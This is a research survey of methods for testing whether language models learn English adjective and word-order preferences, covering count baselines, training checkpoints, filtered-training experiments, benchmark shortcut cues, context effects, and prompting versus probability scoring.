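Jumelet and colleagues took both approaches in their study of adjective order. They collected 9,396 English sentences with two adjectives before a noun, covering 2,341 different adjectives, and swapped the adjectives in each, adjusting *a* or *an* where necessary. They scored both versions with eight Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Researchers can search the Pile, the collection of about 300 billion tokens these models learned from, and download copies of each model from many points in its training.

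With the preceding part of the sentence as context, accuracy rose from 85.0% for the smallest model to 91.7% for the largest. It levelled off at about a billion parameters, although the average margin kept growing. Four newer models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, scored between 89.0% and 90.6%.

The simplest baseline compares two counts:

count score = log(count of *large wooden*) − log(count of *wooden large*)

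If the Pile contained *large wooden* 900 times and *wooden large* 30 times, the score would be ln 30, or about 3.4, and the baseline would choose the expected order. The baseline does not use the noun, the meanings of the words or any other pair of adjectives. The table compares it with the largest Pythia model and with other simple predictors.

| Predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pythia-12B, with the preceding context | 91.7% |
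| Pythia-12B, with only *The* before the phrase | 88.1% |
| Counts of the two adjectives together | 86.8% |
| Counts of the whole three-word phrase | 76.7% |
| More subjective adjective first | 69.3% |
| Adjective more closely associated with the noun second | 62.4% |
| Counts of the second adjective with the noun | 60.6% |
| More frequent adjective first | 55.2% |

The three-word counts do worse than the two-word counts because many of the phrases never occur in the Pile. The fairest comparison for the two-word counts is with the model without context, which is only 1.3 percentage points more accurate, a difference of about 120 of the 9,396 phrases.

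This doesn't show that the model works by counting pairs, because the counts reflect what writers prefer, and a model that had learned a perfect rule would also agree with the counts on most phrases. The rank correlation between the count scores and the model's margins without context was 0.56, which leaves much of the variation in the strength of the model's preferences unexplained.

The baseline may also look better than it should. Jumelet and colleagues took their sentences from a corpus that includes Wikipedia and books, and so does the Pile. If the Pile contains a test sentence, the expected order has a count of at least one. For a rare pair, the other order often has a count of zero, and then the baseline is bound to be right. The same overlap could raise the model's accuracy.

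### Pairs the model has not seen yet

Testing a model on adjective pairs that never occurred in its training data would rule out memory of those pairs as the reason for its preference. But only 39 of the 9,396 pairs that Jumelet and colleagues used are missing from the Pile. They could have looked for rarer pairs, but would then have needed many human judgments to establish which order was natural.

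They instead used checkpoints, which are saved copies of the models. Their program went through the first 10% of the training text in the order the models read it and recorded when each pair appeared. For each checkpoint, they sorted the phrases by how often the pair had appeared so far: never, once, two to ten times, or more than ten times. They left out every phrase whose swapped order had already appeared. Suppose *gargantuan wooden* first occurs in batch 5,000. The pair is unseen for a checkpoint saved after batch 4,000, and it counts as seen once for a checkpoint saved after batch 8,000, unless it has occurred again by then.

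Accuracy on unseen pairs peaked at about 85%. Both orders of these phrases have a count of zero, so the count baseline could only guess, and memory of the particular pair can't explain the result.

Accuracy on unseen pairs fell as training went on. This could happen without the model getting worse at them, because it sees the common pairs first, which can leave a smaller, harder set. Suppose 1,000 pairs are unseen at an early checkpoint, 800 easy and 200 hard, and the model gets 90% of the easy pairs and 65% of the hard ones right. Its accuracy is 85%. If only 100 easy and 100 hard pairs are still unseen later, its accuracy is 77.5%, even though it does as well on each kind as before.

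The same problem affects the comparison between unseen pairs and pairs seen once. The models were more accurate on pairs seen once, but part of that difference may come from which phrases are in each group rather than from the single example. When Jumelet and colleagues followed 27 pairs that occurred exactly once in that part of the text, they found no clear jump in the margin after the pair appeared.

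Even if a model has never seen *gargantuan* and *wooden* together, it may have learned the position each word usually takes, which would be enough to choose the right order. It may also have learned the sequence *wooden box*. So the checkpoint results rule out memory of the pair, but they don't show whether the model learned a rule about size and material.

### Help from the preceding words

The preceding context made the largest Pythia model more accurate. Jumelet and colleagues checked whether any text would have had this effect by replacing the true context with the contexts of 500 other phrases and averaging the margins. The true context increased the margin in 65.1% of cases and the random contexts in only 39.6%, so the gain depends on what the context contains.

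Some of the gain could come from remembering whole passages. The study lists five phrases as striking examples of improvement from context, and three of them come from famous texts (Shakespeare's *Henry IV, Part 2*, Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings* and a speech by Theodore Roosevelt). For Shakespeare's *busy giddy minds*, the context raised the margin from 1.9 to 26.2. A model that has memorised the line can complete it from the opening words, and a random context removes that cue. *Busy* is also a verb in this line, not an adjective, so swapping the words breaks the grammar. These examples are extreme, and the study does not estimate how many of the 9,396 sentences the models had memorised.

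For the phrases where context mattered most to the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the researchers estimated how much each earlier word contributed to the margin. The word that contributed most was often an article, adverb or preposition directly before the adjectives. In 84.0% of these cases, that word occurs in the Pile more often before the first adjective than before the second, compared with 61.7% for all the phrases. This is another effect of short word sequences. In other cases, the word that contributed most was an earlier adjective or noun. These earlier adjectives tended to be closer in meaning to the first adjective of the pair than to the second.

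Context did not help more with pairs that writers use in both orders, where information about the situation should be most useful. Each phrase had only one true context, so the experiment can't show that the model would reverse its preference in a situation that favored the other order.

### People remember sequences too

Linguists have proposed many general principles behind adjective order. Speakers tend to put shorter, more frequent and more subjective adjectives first, and to keep an adjective next to the noun if the two often occur together. According to Jumelet and colleagues, the best combination of such principles explains only about 71% of people's preferences.

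Pythia's 91.7% measures how often the model agrees with a writer, while the 71% measures how well the principles predict people, so the two figures don't show that Pythia orders adjectives better than people do. Nobody has asked a group of speakers to choose between the two orders of all these phrases, so we don't know how often one person would agree with another. The principles could fall short because other principles also matter, because speakers disagree, or because people repeat combinations they have heard many times.

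Jumelet and colleagues cite research suggesting that people repeat familiar combinations, although it hasn't dealt with adjectives specifically. The best available comparison is with pairs such as *salt and pepper*. People rely on experience to order common pairs and mainly on general tendencies to order rare ones. A model that has memorised *big black* therefore resembles people in that respect. It would differ from them if it also relied on one or two remembered examples where a person would follow the general pattern.

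Language models combine the two kinds of evidence to some extent. *Transformers perform adaptive partial pooling* (Kapatsinski, 2026) shows that a transformer's prediction for a particular context also draws on what it has learned from similar contexts, especially when there are many different ones. This effect weakened with repeated passes through the training text. Kapatsinski suspects that heavily trained models rely on rare, specific contexts more than people do, but the experiments did not test this against human data.

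### Removing the examples before training

With the checkpoint method, researchers can't control what text the model has already been trained on. In filtered training, they remove a construction from a corpus, train a new model on the rest, and test it on that construction. If the filter removed every example and the model still favours the right order, it must have learned this from other sentences.

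Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld based their experiment on research with people. In a 2014 study, the linguists Jennifer Culbertson and David Adger taught English speakers an invented language in which each noun came with a single modifier, such as a word for *this*, *two* or *green*. When the participants had to combine two modifiers, they usually put adjectives closest to the noun and demonstratives (*this* or *these*) furthest away. This order follows the way the meanings combine. In *these two fluffy dogs*, *fluffy* describes the dogs, *two* counts the fluffy dogs, and *these* picks out the two. In a survey of 576 languages, 472 had orders of this kind.

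To train the models, Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld started with 100 million tokens of Wikipedia. They used a program to find 148,367 sentences in which a noun had more than one kind of modifier and rewrite them so that each noun kept only one. *These two dogs* became *these dogs* in one version and *two dogs* in another. They trained models of three sizes, with five runs per size, and tested them on 150 pairs, 50 for each combination of two modifiers. The table gives the results.

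| Parameters | Accuracy on all pairs | Average margin | Accuracy on demonstrative and numeral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 million | 76.0% | 1.12 | 94% |
| 110 million | 73.3% | 1.11 | 94% |
| 350 million | 70.0% | 0.87 | 80% |

Models of all three sizes favoured the expected order significantly more often than chance, and the differences between them were too small to be reliable. The models did best on phrases such as *these two dogs* and showed the weakest preference when a phrase combined a demonstrative with an adjective, as in *these fluffy dogs*. People in the experiments with invented languages usually show their strongest preference for that combination, so the models probably favour the same order as people for different reasons.

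One proposed explanation for the human preference is word association. *Fluffy* goes with a few nouns such as *dogs*, while *these* goes with almost any noun, so a learner who puts closely associated words side by side will get the usual order. On average, the associations in the training text fit this explanation, since they were strongest for adjectives and weakest for demonstratives. But when Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld used them to predict each model's preference pair by pair, the predictions were right only 52% to 54% of the time, so word association of this kind does not explain what the models learned.

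The filter left some relevant evidence in the training text. It ignored articles and treated a series of adjectives as one modifier, so *the two dogs*, *the fluffy dogs* and *large wooden box* all remained. The experiment therefore can't show how models learn to order one adjective relative to another. The models may also have treated *these* like *the*, which always came at the front of phrases in their training text.

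Analogy with articles can't be the whole explanation. It predicts a strong preference for *these fluffy dogs*, where the models' preference was weakest, and it doesn't explain why they still favoured the expected order in *two fluffy dogs*. One possible explanation for the weak result with demonstratives and adjectives, which nobody has tested, is that the wrong order can begin with a familiar sequence. Adjectives often come before *that* when it introduces a clause, as in *it is clear that dogs bark*.

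Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld did not train comparison models on unfiltered text. Models this small might have made some of the same errors even if the removed examples had been in their training data, so it is unknown how many errors the filtering caused.

### Reversing the evidence

Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences*. They studied the tendency to put the shorter phrase first, as in *gave it to the boy who signed up for the class*. They trained small models on different versions of the same 88 million words and tested them on 2,000 pairs of datives from unseen text.

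The next table gives the correlation between the difference in length and the preference for the double-object form. A negative value means the model tends to put the shorter phrase first.

| Datives in the training text | Correlation |
|---|---|
| In the writers' own order | −0.43 |
| Each one in both orders | −0.33 |
| Removed | −0.24 |
| Removed, with similar constructions | −0.22 |
| Each one in the opposite order | 0.03 |

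Models that had never seen a dative still preferred to put the shorter phrase first, although less strongly. It made little difference to also remove the similar constructions in the fourth row, which have two phrases after the verb, such as *sprayed the paint on the wall*. Models trained on the last version of the text, where nearly all the datives went against the usual tendency, ended up with almost no preference instead of the opposite one. This is what one would expect if they were still learning the usual order from the rest of the text.

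To test whether this preference came from English word order in general, Yao and colleagues took the text without datives or similar constructions and reordered the phrases in every sentence. Models trained on text with shorter phrases first also put the shorter phrase first in datives. Models trained on text with phrases in random order showed no significant preference. When longer phrases came first and every phrase ended with its main word, roughly as in Japanese, the models preferred to put the longer phrase first in datives.

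None of these models had learned about datives directly, so they must have extended a tendency from other constructions. Poor learning of the artificial text doesn't explain the pattern. A version with long phrases first but without the rule about main words had lower perplexity than the random version, yet models trained on it showed even less tendency to put short phrases first.

A few overlooked datives could spoil such an experiment. The researchers read 4,000 of the sentences that their program had classified as containing no dative, and found one that did. They estimated that the program had missed about 2,250 datives in the whole text. To offset these, they added to the versions with balanced or removed datives the same number of datives in the opposite order.

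The result applies only to length. Speakers also tend to mention people before things, but even the models trained on ordinary text did not show this tendency consistently across verbs.

### An order that breaks the usual rule

*A beautiful five days* is good English, although the adjective comes before the numeral and *a* normally can't introduce a plural noun. A model that had learned only the general order, from phrases like *two fluffy dogs*, would get it wrong. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) trained models on versions of a 100-million-word corpus with and without this construction, which occurs only 2,448 times in the original, in about 0.02% of the sentences.

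The test was stricter than an ordinary minimal pair. For each of 2,027 phrases, the good version had to score higher than four faulty ones:

- *a five beautiful days*, with the other order
- *beautiful five days*, without the article
- *a five days*, without the adjective
- *a beautiful days*, without the numeral

A model that guessed would win all four comparisons 6.25% of the time. Misra and Mahowald used SLOR, calculated only for the phrase, to correct for changes in word frequency between the corpora. Models trained on the full corpus got 70% of the items right, and models trained without any detected examples still got 47%. Models that counted sequences of two or four words scored 0%.

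These figures only partly measure word order, because three of the four faulty versions leave something out. A counting model that always ranked one of the shorter versions above the correct one would score 0% even if it got the order right every time. It quite possibly does get the order right here, since adjectives follow *a* or *an* about 15 times as often as numerals do in this corpus, which favours *a beautiful five* over *a five beautiful*.

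In one version of their training corpus, Misra and Mahowald replaced every phrase like *a beautiful five days* with an impossible order, as in *five beautiful a days*. Models trained on this text got only 37% of the items right when tested on that same order. Models that had seen no examples of the real construction did better on it than these models did on the order they had seen. The rest of the English in the corpus must therefore help models learn the real order.

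Misra and Mahowald looked for that support by also removing other phrases. Models trained without phrases that treat a plural amount as a single unit, such as *a few days* and *five miles is a long way*, gave the missing construction clearly lower scores. Removing a larger number of random sentences had a smaller effect. Surprisingly, removing phrases such as *the beautiful five days* made almost no difference, although they have the same order of adjective and numeral as the missing construction.

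Scores also fell when the researchers made adjectives and numerals equally common after *a* and *an*. The four-word counting model was sensitive to this change too, but hardly to any of the others. The language models therefore relied partly on a word-sequence statistic and partly on related constructions that such a statistic doesn't capture.

The examples themselves helped more when they varied. Misra and Mahowald split them into two halves, one with many different words and one that repeated the same words. Models trained on the varied half generally gave new phrases higher scores, although variety in the numeral made little difference. If a model only stored phrases, we would not expect it to do better on new ones after training on a wider range.

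### What other sentences can teach

Misra and Mahowald had to guess in advance which constructions might help. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, instead used influence functions, which estimate how much each training sentence contributed to a model's margins. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena in BLiMP, they took the 60,000 most helpful sentences that did not contain the phenomenon, removed them from the corpus and retrained the model.

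For all 15 phenomena, removing the helpful sentences lowered accuracy more than removing a matching set of random sentences, by a median of about 12 percentage points. The helpful sentences shared only slightly more vocabulary with the test items than random sentences did, but they contained part of the relevant structure at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random ones. For example, *Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves* helped with pairs in which *themselves* refers to a subject that contains a relative clause.

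Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) reached a less favourable result with much more text in *Under the Influence*. They removed examples of four phenomena from corpora of up to 5.6 billion tokens. With the two largest corpora, accuracy on three of the four fell to about chance or below. On pairs with words like *anymore*, accuracy dropped from 86% to 54%. This loss was larger than with the smaller corpora, so more text of other kinds did not make up for the missing examples.

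Sindlinger and colleagues chose phenomena they expected to depend on particular examples, such as sentences with *himself* or *anymore*. A model can hardly work out from other sentences that *anymore* needs a negation, but almost every English sentence contains some evidence about whether short phrases come first. Neither study is mainly about word order, but together they suggest that a model's success after filtering depends on how much of the pattern other constructions share.

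### Is there a line between analogy and rule?

Memorizing exact word sequences can't explain the results on unseen pairs or on constructions missing from the training data. Analogy explains these results better than a fully general rule does, because the preferences weakened when related constructions were removed and strengthened when the examples were more varied. This evidence is not decisive, though, because a model might also learn a general rule less reliably from fewer or less varied examples.

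*Humans and transformer LMs* (Jian and Manning, 2026) tracks GPT-2's predictions during training after verbs such as *give* and *sell* and after verbs of motion such as *go* and *walk*. Predictions for the two classes became distinct about 50 training steps before predictions for verbs within a class began to differ. Jian and Manning took this as evidence that the model learns abstract classes before it learns patterns specific to individual words.

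Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, showed that a learner without any classes can also produce the sequence in which verb classes separate before individual verbs. They simulated learners that kept separate statistics for each verb and never used one verb to predict another. Each learner began by treating all following words as equally likely. When a single observation changed a learner's estimates a lot, the individual verbs diverged first in about 99% of the simulations. When it changed them the least, the classes separated first in 70%. The fact that Pythia's adjective preferences had largely formed after about 1.4% of training is therefore not evidence of a rule either.

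They also doubt that the distinction makes sense for a neural network. What the network learns about *give* includes what *give* shares with *sell*, and it stores both in the same numbers. The same could be true of *large*. If a model has learned that *large* comes before *wooden*, *metal* and *plastic*, and that *small* and *huge* behave similarly, there may be no further rule about size and material for it to learn.

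Researchers have not yet run the most direct test of how far the preference for adjective order extends. Jumelet and colleagues suggest removing every phrase with two adjectives from the training text, then checking whether a new model trained on the rest still prefers *large wooden box* over *wooden large box*. The remaining text would include *large box* and *wooden box*, but never one adjective before another. If the preference disappeared, models would seem to need examples of stacked adjectives, even if they don't need the exact pair.

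Such a test should also examine why a model gives the other order a low probability. *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (2026) notes that most filtered-training studies investigate what helps a model extend a pattern and neglect what stops it. In ordinary text, every *large wooden box* is also evidence against *wooden large box*, because the writer could have used that order and did not. Removing all stacked adjectives removes both the examples of the usual order and the evidence against the other. Researchers could separate the two by restoring only some of the phrases, such as those that combine size and colour adjectives but not size and material.

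## How do templates, prompts and surrounding text change the result?

A researcher comparing *large wooden box* with *wooden large box* has to put each phrase in a sentence, which often comes from a template. The researcher may also put other text before the sentence, or ask the model a question instead of measuring the sentence's probability. Each of these choices can change the same model's score.

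### Shallow cues in sentence templates

Items built from one template are not independent tests, and the template can also create an accidental pattern that separates every expected sentence from its partner. Suppose all the items have the form *She opened the large wooden box*, with ten size adjectives and ten material adjectives. The expected version is always the one with a size adjective right after *the*. A model that had learned only that these ten words often follow *the* would get a perfect score.

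Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, looked for such patterns in BLiMP and in Zorro, a similar benchmark with a simpler vocabulary for models trained on speech to children. For each paradigm, they wrote a short rule that used particular words, endings or positions but not grammatical structure. For pairs like *Whose hat should Tonya wear?* and *Whose should Tonya wear hat?*, the rule was to choose the sentence whose second word is not an auxiliary such as *should*. This rule picked the grammatical sentence about 97% of the time.

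These rules averaged 84.35% on BLiMP and 93.97% on Zorro. Their BLiMP average is higher than that of any of the seven recent base models that White and Arase scored by sentence probability.

The rules show that a system could pass much of the benchmark without grammar, but not that language models do so. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues wrote each rule knowing which sentences were correct, which language models aren't told. They claim only that it is hard to rule out that models follow these rules. In the pairs about hats, GPT-2 scored 82% and the LSTM 36%, both well below the 97% that the rule would give, which is evidence against these models following it.

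BabyBERTa, a small masked model, was also compared with two 5-gram models trained on the same speech to children. One counted sequences of words, and the other counted sequences of parts of speech, such as article–adjective–noun.

| Benchmark | BabyBERTa | Word 5-grams | Part-of-speech 5-grams | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zorro | 78.9% | 63.4% | 57.6% | 94.0% |
| BLiMP | 60.7% | 50.7% | 37.9% | 84.4% |

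BabyBERTa had the best average score of the three models, but at least one of the two counting models beat it in 11 of Zorro's 23 paradigms and in about a third of BLiMP's. At least one counting model was right on 83.4% of the Zorro pairs and 68.3% of the BLiMP pairs. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues take this as a sign that many paradigms depend on surface properties. These percentages are less impressive than they look, because at least one of two random guesses would be right 75% of the time.

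For adjective order, a researcher can weaken such cues by using some words in both positions. Speakers tend to put size before age and age before material, so *old* should come second in *large old box* and first in *old wooden box*. A model that always puts *old* first would get only half of these items right.

### Odd sentences and the alternatives to templates

Templates also produce strange sentences. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues cite *Sam ran around some glaciers* from BLiMP and *the lie on the foot is flat* from Zorro. BLiMP's developers argued that the strangeness does little harm because both sentences in a pair are equally strange. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues reply that it could still interact with the grammatical contrast, and cite evidence that implausible content can affect people's choices between two sentences.

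One recommendation is to use sentences that linguists wrote by hand, such as those in the LI-Adger set. It has 519 sentence types from a linguistics journal and a textbook, with eight sentences of each type, and many people have rated each sentence. All the models tested fell further short of human accuracy on LI-Adger than on BLiMP. A model that counted three-word sequences, scored with SLOR, did about as well as BabyBERTa.

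The eight sentences of a type have the same structure but different words, so an ideal measure of grammar should give them similar scores. After putting all the scores on a common scale, Vázquez Martínez and colleagues found that people's ratings varied by 0.29 standard deviations within a type, compared with 0.45 to 0.55 for the neural models. But single-sentence scores also depend on how common the words are, so comparing margins within pairs would be fairer. Low variation also doesn't show that a model knows grammar, since the three-word model's log probabilities varied by only 0.33.

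Hand-written examples can have faulty labels too. One pair in LI-Adger consists of *Sarah counted the change accurately* and *Sarah accurately counted the change*, and the second is marked unacceptable in the source. People rated the two almost identically, at 1.23 and 1.21 on the standardised scale, so these speakers would not consider it an error for a model to favour the second order.

Hu and colleagues cite this study as an example of a different risk. If the sentences in a pair have only loosely matched messages, models may look worse than they are. This is a reasonable objection to conclusions drawn from the low scores on LI-Adger, but it does not apply to the finding about shallow rules, which concerns high scores. Two orders of the same words usually have closely matched messages, but a template can still reveal which order is expected.

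Taking sentences from a corpus avoids strange content and gives more varied structures. However, the original sentence may be in the model's training data, and its word order reflects only one writer's choice.

*Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* tested nine models on sentence pairs chosen because the models disagreed about them. Golan and colleagues first paired eight-word sentences from Reddit at random and asked 100 English speakers which sentence in each pair they would be more likely to encounter. On average, two models agreed on 84.5% of these random pairs, and the models did not differ significantly in how well they predicted people's choices.

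The team then searched the corpus for pairs in which one model ranked the first sentence high and the second low, while another model did the reverse. The models differed clearly on 360 such pairs, and GPT-2 predicted people's choices better than every other model except RoBERTa. The team also created new pairs by replacing words one at a time to lower one model's probability without lowering the other's. The models differed even more on these pairs, and the simplest models predicted well below 50% of people's choices.

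Some of the artificial sentences were nonsense. GPT-2 gave *Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope* a much higher probability than *You can reach his stories on an instant*, although all ten people preferred the second sentence. This is a useful example of a model's failure, but the two sentences have almost nothing in common, so it doesn't show which rule the model broke.

A researcher could apply the same idea to word order by scoring a large pool of reordered pairs with two models and asking speakers to judge only the pairs on which the models disagree. This would use the speakers' time efficiently, but the resulting accuracies would not measure how well the models handle word order in general, because the selection leaves out every pair that both models get right or both get wrong.

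### Text before the sentence

Most tests score each sentence with nothing before it, although models learn from long texts. In *Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context*, Sinha, Gauthier and colleagues (2023) put up to about 1,000 tokens of other text before sentence pairs from the BLiMP and SyntaxGym benchmarks, using the same text for both sentences in a pair. They tested GPT-2 and five OPT models with 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters.

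The table shows how accuracy on BLiMP changed with long preceding texts.

| Preceding text | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random Wikipedia sentences | No significant change |
| Acceptable sentences testing other phenomena | Up to about 5 points higher |
| Acceptable sentences testing the same phenomenon | 15 points higher or more |
| Unacceptable sentences testing other phenomena | Up to about 20 points lower |
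| Unacceptable sentences testing the same phenomenon | 50 to 80 points lower |

After many sentences with the same kind of error, the models chose the faulty version far more often than chance. The largest model lost the most accuracy. Other kinds of errors had a much smaller effect, so the models were mainly continuing a specific pattern rather than switching to bad English in general.

Sinha and colleagues tested how abstract this pattern was by adding adverbs, clauses or quotation frames to the preceding sentences for the 20 phenomena with the strongest effects. The additions moved the important words to other positions but weakened the effect only slightly. Shared vocabulary did not explain the effect either. The researchers conclude that the models compare the structure of the preceding sentences with that of the test sentence.

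That is probably right for many phenomena, but models could also be relying on shallow cues in BLiMP. A model could learn from a long series of sentences like *Whose should Tonya wear hat?* that an auxiliary comes right after *whose*. This cue would still work if an adverb or a clause were added at the start of the sentence.

After a page of phrases such as *wooden large box* and *metal small chair*, a model may well give *plastic huge cup* a higher probability than *huge plastic cup*. It would be following the pattern in the preceding text, even though it still had the usual English preference. Researchers should therefore score each item in a fresh context rather than test a list of items in one conversation.

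The models in this experiment are old and small by current standards. Newer models are generally better at picking up patterns from a few examples, so similar sentences may affect them at least as much. Other kinds of context also affect newer models. Pasternak's 2026 experiment on emphasis showed that a preceding question changes the scores of current models, and Ide and colleagues found that a single introductory sentence can change the accuracy of models from 2024.

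### Reading a probability or asking a question

A researcher can score the same pair in at least four ways. They can measure the probability of each sentence alone, or after an introduction such as "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable." They can also ask the model about one sentence at a time and measure the probability of the answer "Yes", or show it both sentences and ask which is better.

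Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the probabilities models give to bare sentences with their answers to two kinds of question. One kind showed the model both sentences of a pair, and the other asked about each sentence separately. They tested three Flan-T5 models and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on 735 English pairs, using three wordings for each question. Probabilities gave the most accurate results for nearly every model. Questions that showed both sentences worked better than questions about a single sentence.

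Chinese was an exception. GPT-3.5 got about 80% of sentence pairs right when asked to compare the sentences, but only about 60% when judged by sentence probabilities. Hu and Levy suggest that OpenAI had optimised the model for English, and that the Chinese text in the question helped it score Chinese sentences.

An earlier version of the paper, *Prompt-based methods may underestimate large language models' linguistic generalizations*, reports how closely the two methods agreed on individual items. The correlation was 0.63 to 0.79 for predicting the next word, depending on the wording, but only 0.20 to 0.24 for judging and comparing sentences. A model's answer to a question is therefore a poor guide to the size of the margin between two sentences.

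Hu and Levy relate this gap to the linguistic distinction between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, what the speaker does in a particular situation. On this view, the probabilities contain the model's knowledge of the language, and a wrong answer may show only that the model failed to use it. The linguist Roni Katzir rejects the distinction for language models, arguing that a person who misjudges a sentence may get it right with more time, but more time doesn't help a model. Hu and Levy point out that examples in the prompt or written-out reasoning can correct a model's errors.

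Sinha and colleagues found that sentence probabilities also change with the preceding text, which complicates both positions. Even the score of a sentence presented alone depends on the conditions of the test, so it does not directly show what the model has learned.

### Why later results favoured questions

Ide and colleagues obtained much better results with questions. They used newer models, but they also scored the answers differently. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 90% for the acceptable sentence and 70% for the unacceptable one. Hu and Levy required "Yes" for the first and "No" for the second, so this model would get one of the two right. Ide and colleagues compared the two probabilities of "Yes", which cancels a general tendency to say yes, so this model would succeed.

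Each introduction and question had five versions. The next table gives the average accuracy on BLiMP, with the standard deviation across the five versions.

| Model | Bare sentence | After an introduction | Yes or no | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 79.6 | 84.4 ± 0.5 | 73.6 ± 3.2 | 77.4 ± 3.6 |
| Llama-3 Instruct | 77.1 | 83.5 ± 0.5 | 88.9 ± 0.3 | 81.9 ± 3.7 |
| Mixtral | 82.5 | 84.0 ± 0.5 | 84.1 ± 1.2 | 76.5 ± 4.3 |
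| Mixtral Instruct | 82.3 | 83.5 ± 0.9 | 84.0 ± 2.0 | 80.5 ± 3.5 |
| Qwen2 | 80.4 | 83.9 ± 0.3 | 89.0 ± 0.2 | 80.8 ± 1.1 |
| Qwen2 Instruct | 79.7 | 80.1 ± 1.0 | 86.8 ± 0.4 | 82.5 ± 0.3 |

The base version of Llama-3 is most accurate when an introduction precedes the sentence and least accurate with yes-or-no questions. Instruction tuning lowered its accuracy on bare sentences by 2.5 points and raised it on yes-or-no questions by 15.3 points. These opposite shifts are unlikely to reflect a change in the model's grammar. The tuning probably made it better at answering questions and slightly worse at predicting isolated sentences.

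In Chinese, the introduction gave the best results for all six models. The yes-or-no question scored lower than the bare sentence for five of them, by up to 8.6 points, so no method is best for every language and model.

The introduction raised accuracy by 0.4 to 6.4 points in English and by 0.6 to 2.5 in Chinese. The introduction's own probability cancels out of the margin, so the gain must come from how the introduction changes the probability of each sentence. A statement that the next sentence is acceptable usually comes before a well-formed example, so it makes errors less likely. The gain probably doesn't come from just having text before the sentence, since random Wikipedia sentences didn't raise accuracy in the older models. An introduction that doesn't mention grammar, such as "The next sentence is in English," would test this directly.

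Yes-or-no questions did better on agreement between subjects and verbs, while introductions did better on ellipsis and on words such as *every* and *several*. Ide and colleagues also combined the two methods by majority vote. With Qwen2, three yes-or-no versions and two introductions together reached 90.2%, above individual human judges but below the judges' majority vote. Pairs whose two sentences contain the same words remained harder, with a best result of 79.6%, again for Qwen2 with yes-or-no questions, compared with 91.3% on the other pairs.

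The wording of a prompt has to suit the constraint being tested. *Large wooden box* and *wooden large box* are both grammatically acceptable, so researchers should ask the model which order sounds more natural or which one suits the context. The model's answers may also draw on explicit grammar lessons in its training data. It could apply the rule that English puts size before material when asked, even if it followed that rule less reliably in its own writing.

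### When token probabilities are not available

In 2023, Hu and Levy left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI's interface did not return token probabilities for its chat models. *CxMP* reported the same problem with GPT-5 in 2026. Access depends on the provider and the model and can change, so researchers have to check the documentation for the version they plan to test. They should also check which tokens get probabilities, because some interfaces may return them only for text the model writes and not for text the researcher supplies.

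| What the interface returns | What a researcher can measure |
|---|---|
| Probability of every token in supplied text | Margins, perplexity and phrase scores, with or without an introduction |
| Probabilities of tokens the model writes | How probable "Yes" or "A" is as an answer |
| Text only | How often the model gives each answer, and which orders it uses when writing |

If an interface gives probabilities only for the tokens a model generates, a researcher can sometimes rebuild a sentence's probability by supplying its beginning and looking up the next word, one word at a time. The model must continue the text directly, and the interface must list the word the researcher needs. If the interface lists only the few most probable tokens, *wooden* may appear after *the large*, but *large* will often be missing after *the wooden*. The researcher then knows only that its probability is below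 that of the last token on the list.

If the interface returns only text, the researcher can roughly estimate the model's preference by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. If a model gives *large wooden box* in all of 100 independent answers, the other answer's true probability could still be as high as about 3%. The researcher therefore can't tell whether the model chooses the expected order 97% of the time (log-odds of about 3.5) or 99.99% of the time (about 9.2). If the model is set to always select the most probable token, repeating the question adds almost no information.

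When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the probability of its final answer mostly reflects that reasoning, because the answer is almost certain once the reasoning has settled on one phrase. Repeated runs, generating the reasoning afresh each time, better measure how strongly the model prefers one order.

Questions with two options also need to be asked with the options in both orders, because a model may favour whichever comes first. Hu and Levy averaged the results from the two orders, while Ide and colleagues randomised the order and found that a preference for one letter partly explained models' low accuracy on A-or-B questions. If a model chooses *large wooden box* 95% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second, the log-odds are ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.9 and ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.4. Their average, about 1.7, estimates the model's preference for the phrase, and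 half their difference, about 1.3, estimates its preference for the first position.

### One pair in five contexts

With an open model, a researcher can measure how much the surrounding text matters by scoring the same pair in several different contexts. The next table shows invented margins for *She opened the large wooden box* and *She bought the small old house*, each compared with the version that swaps the adjectives.

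| Text before the sentence | *large wooden* | *small old* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | 0.4 |
| It was late in the afternoon. | 4.4 | −0.3 |
| He told us what happened next. | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Here is a sentence from a novel: | 2.9 | −0.7 |
| The following sentence sounds natural: | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| **Average** | **4.0** | **0.3** |
| **Standard deviation** | **0.8** | **0.8** |
| **Wins** | **5 of 5** | **3 of 5** |

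None of the introductions contains the adjectives or the nouns, and all of them can come before either order. The margins vary equally for the two pairs, but the choice of introduction changes which order wins only for *small old*. Reporting the average margin, the range and the number of wins shows this difference. If each pair had been scored only once, on the bare sentences, both would have counted as wins.

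The researcher can calculate accuracy over a whole test set separately for each introduction. Suppose two models score as follows on the same 500 pairs.

| | None | Afternoon | What happened | Novel | Natural | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 86% | 88% | 83% | 81% | 87% | 85.0% |
| Model B | 84% | 86% | 80% | 79% | 85% | 82.8% |

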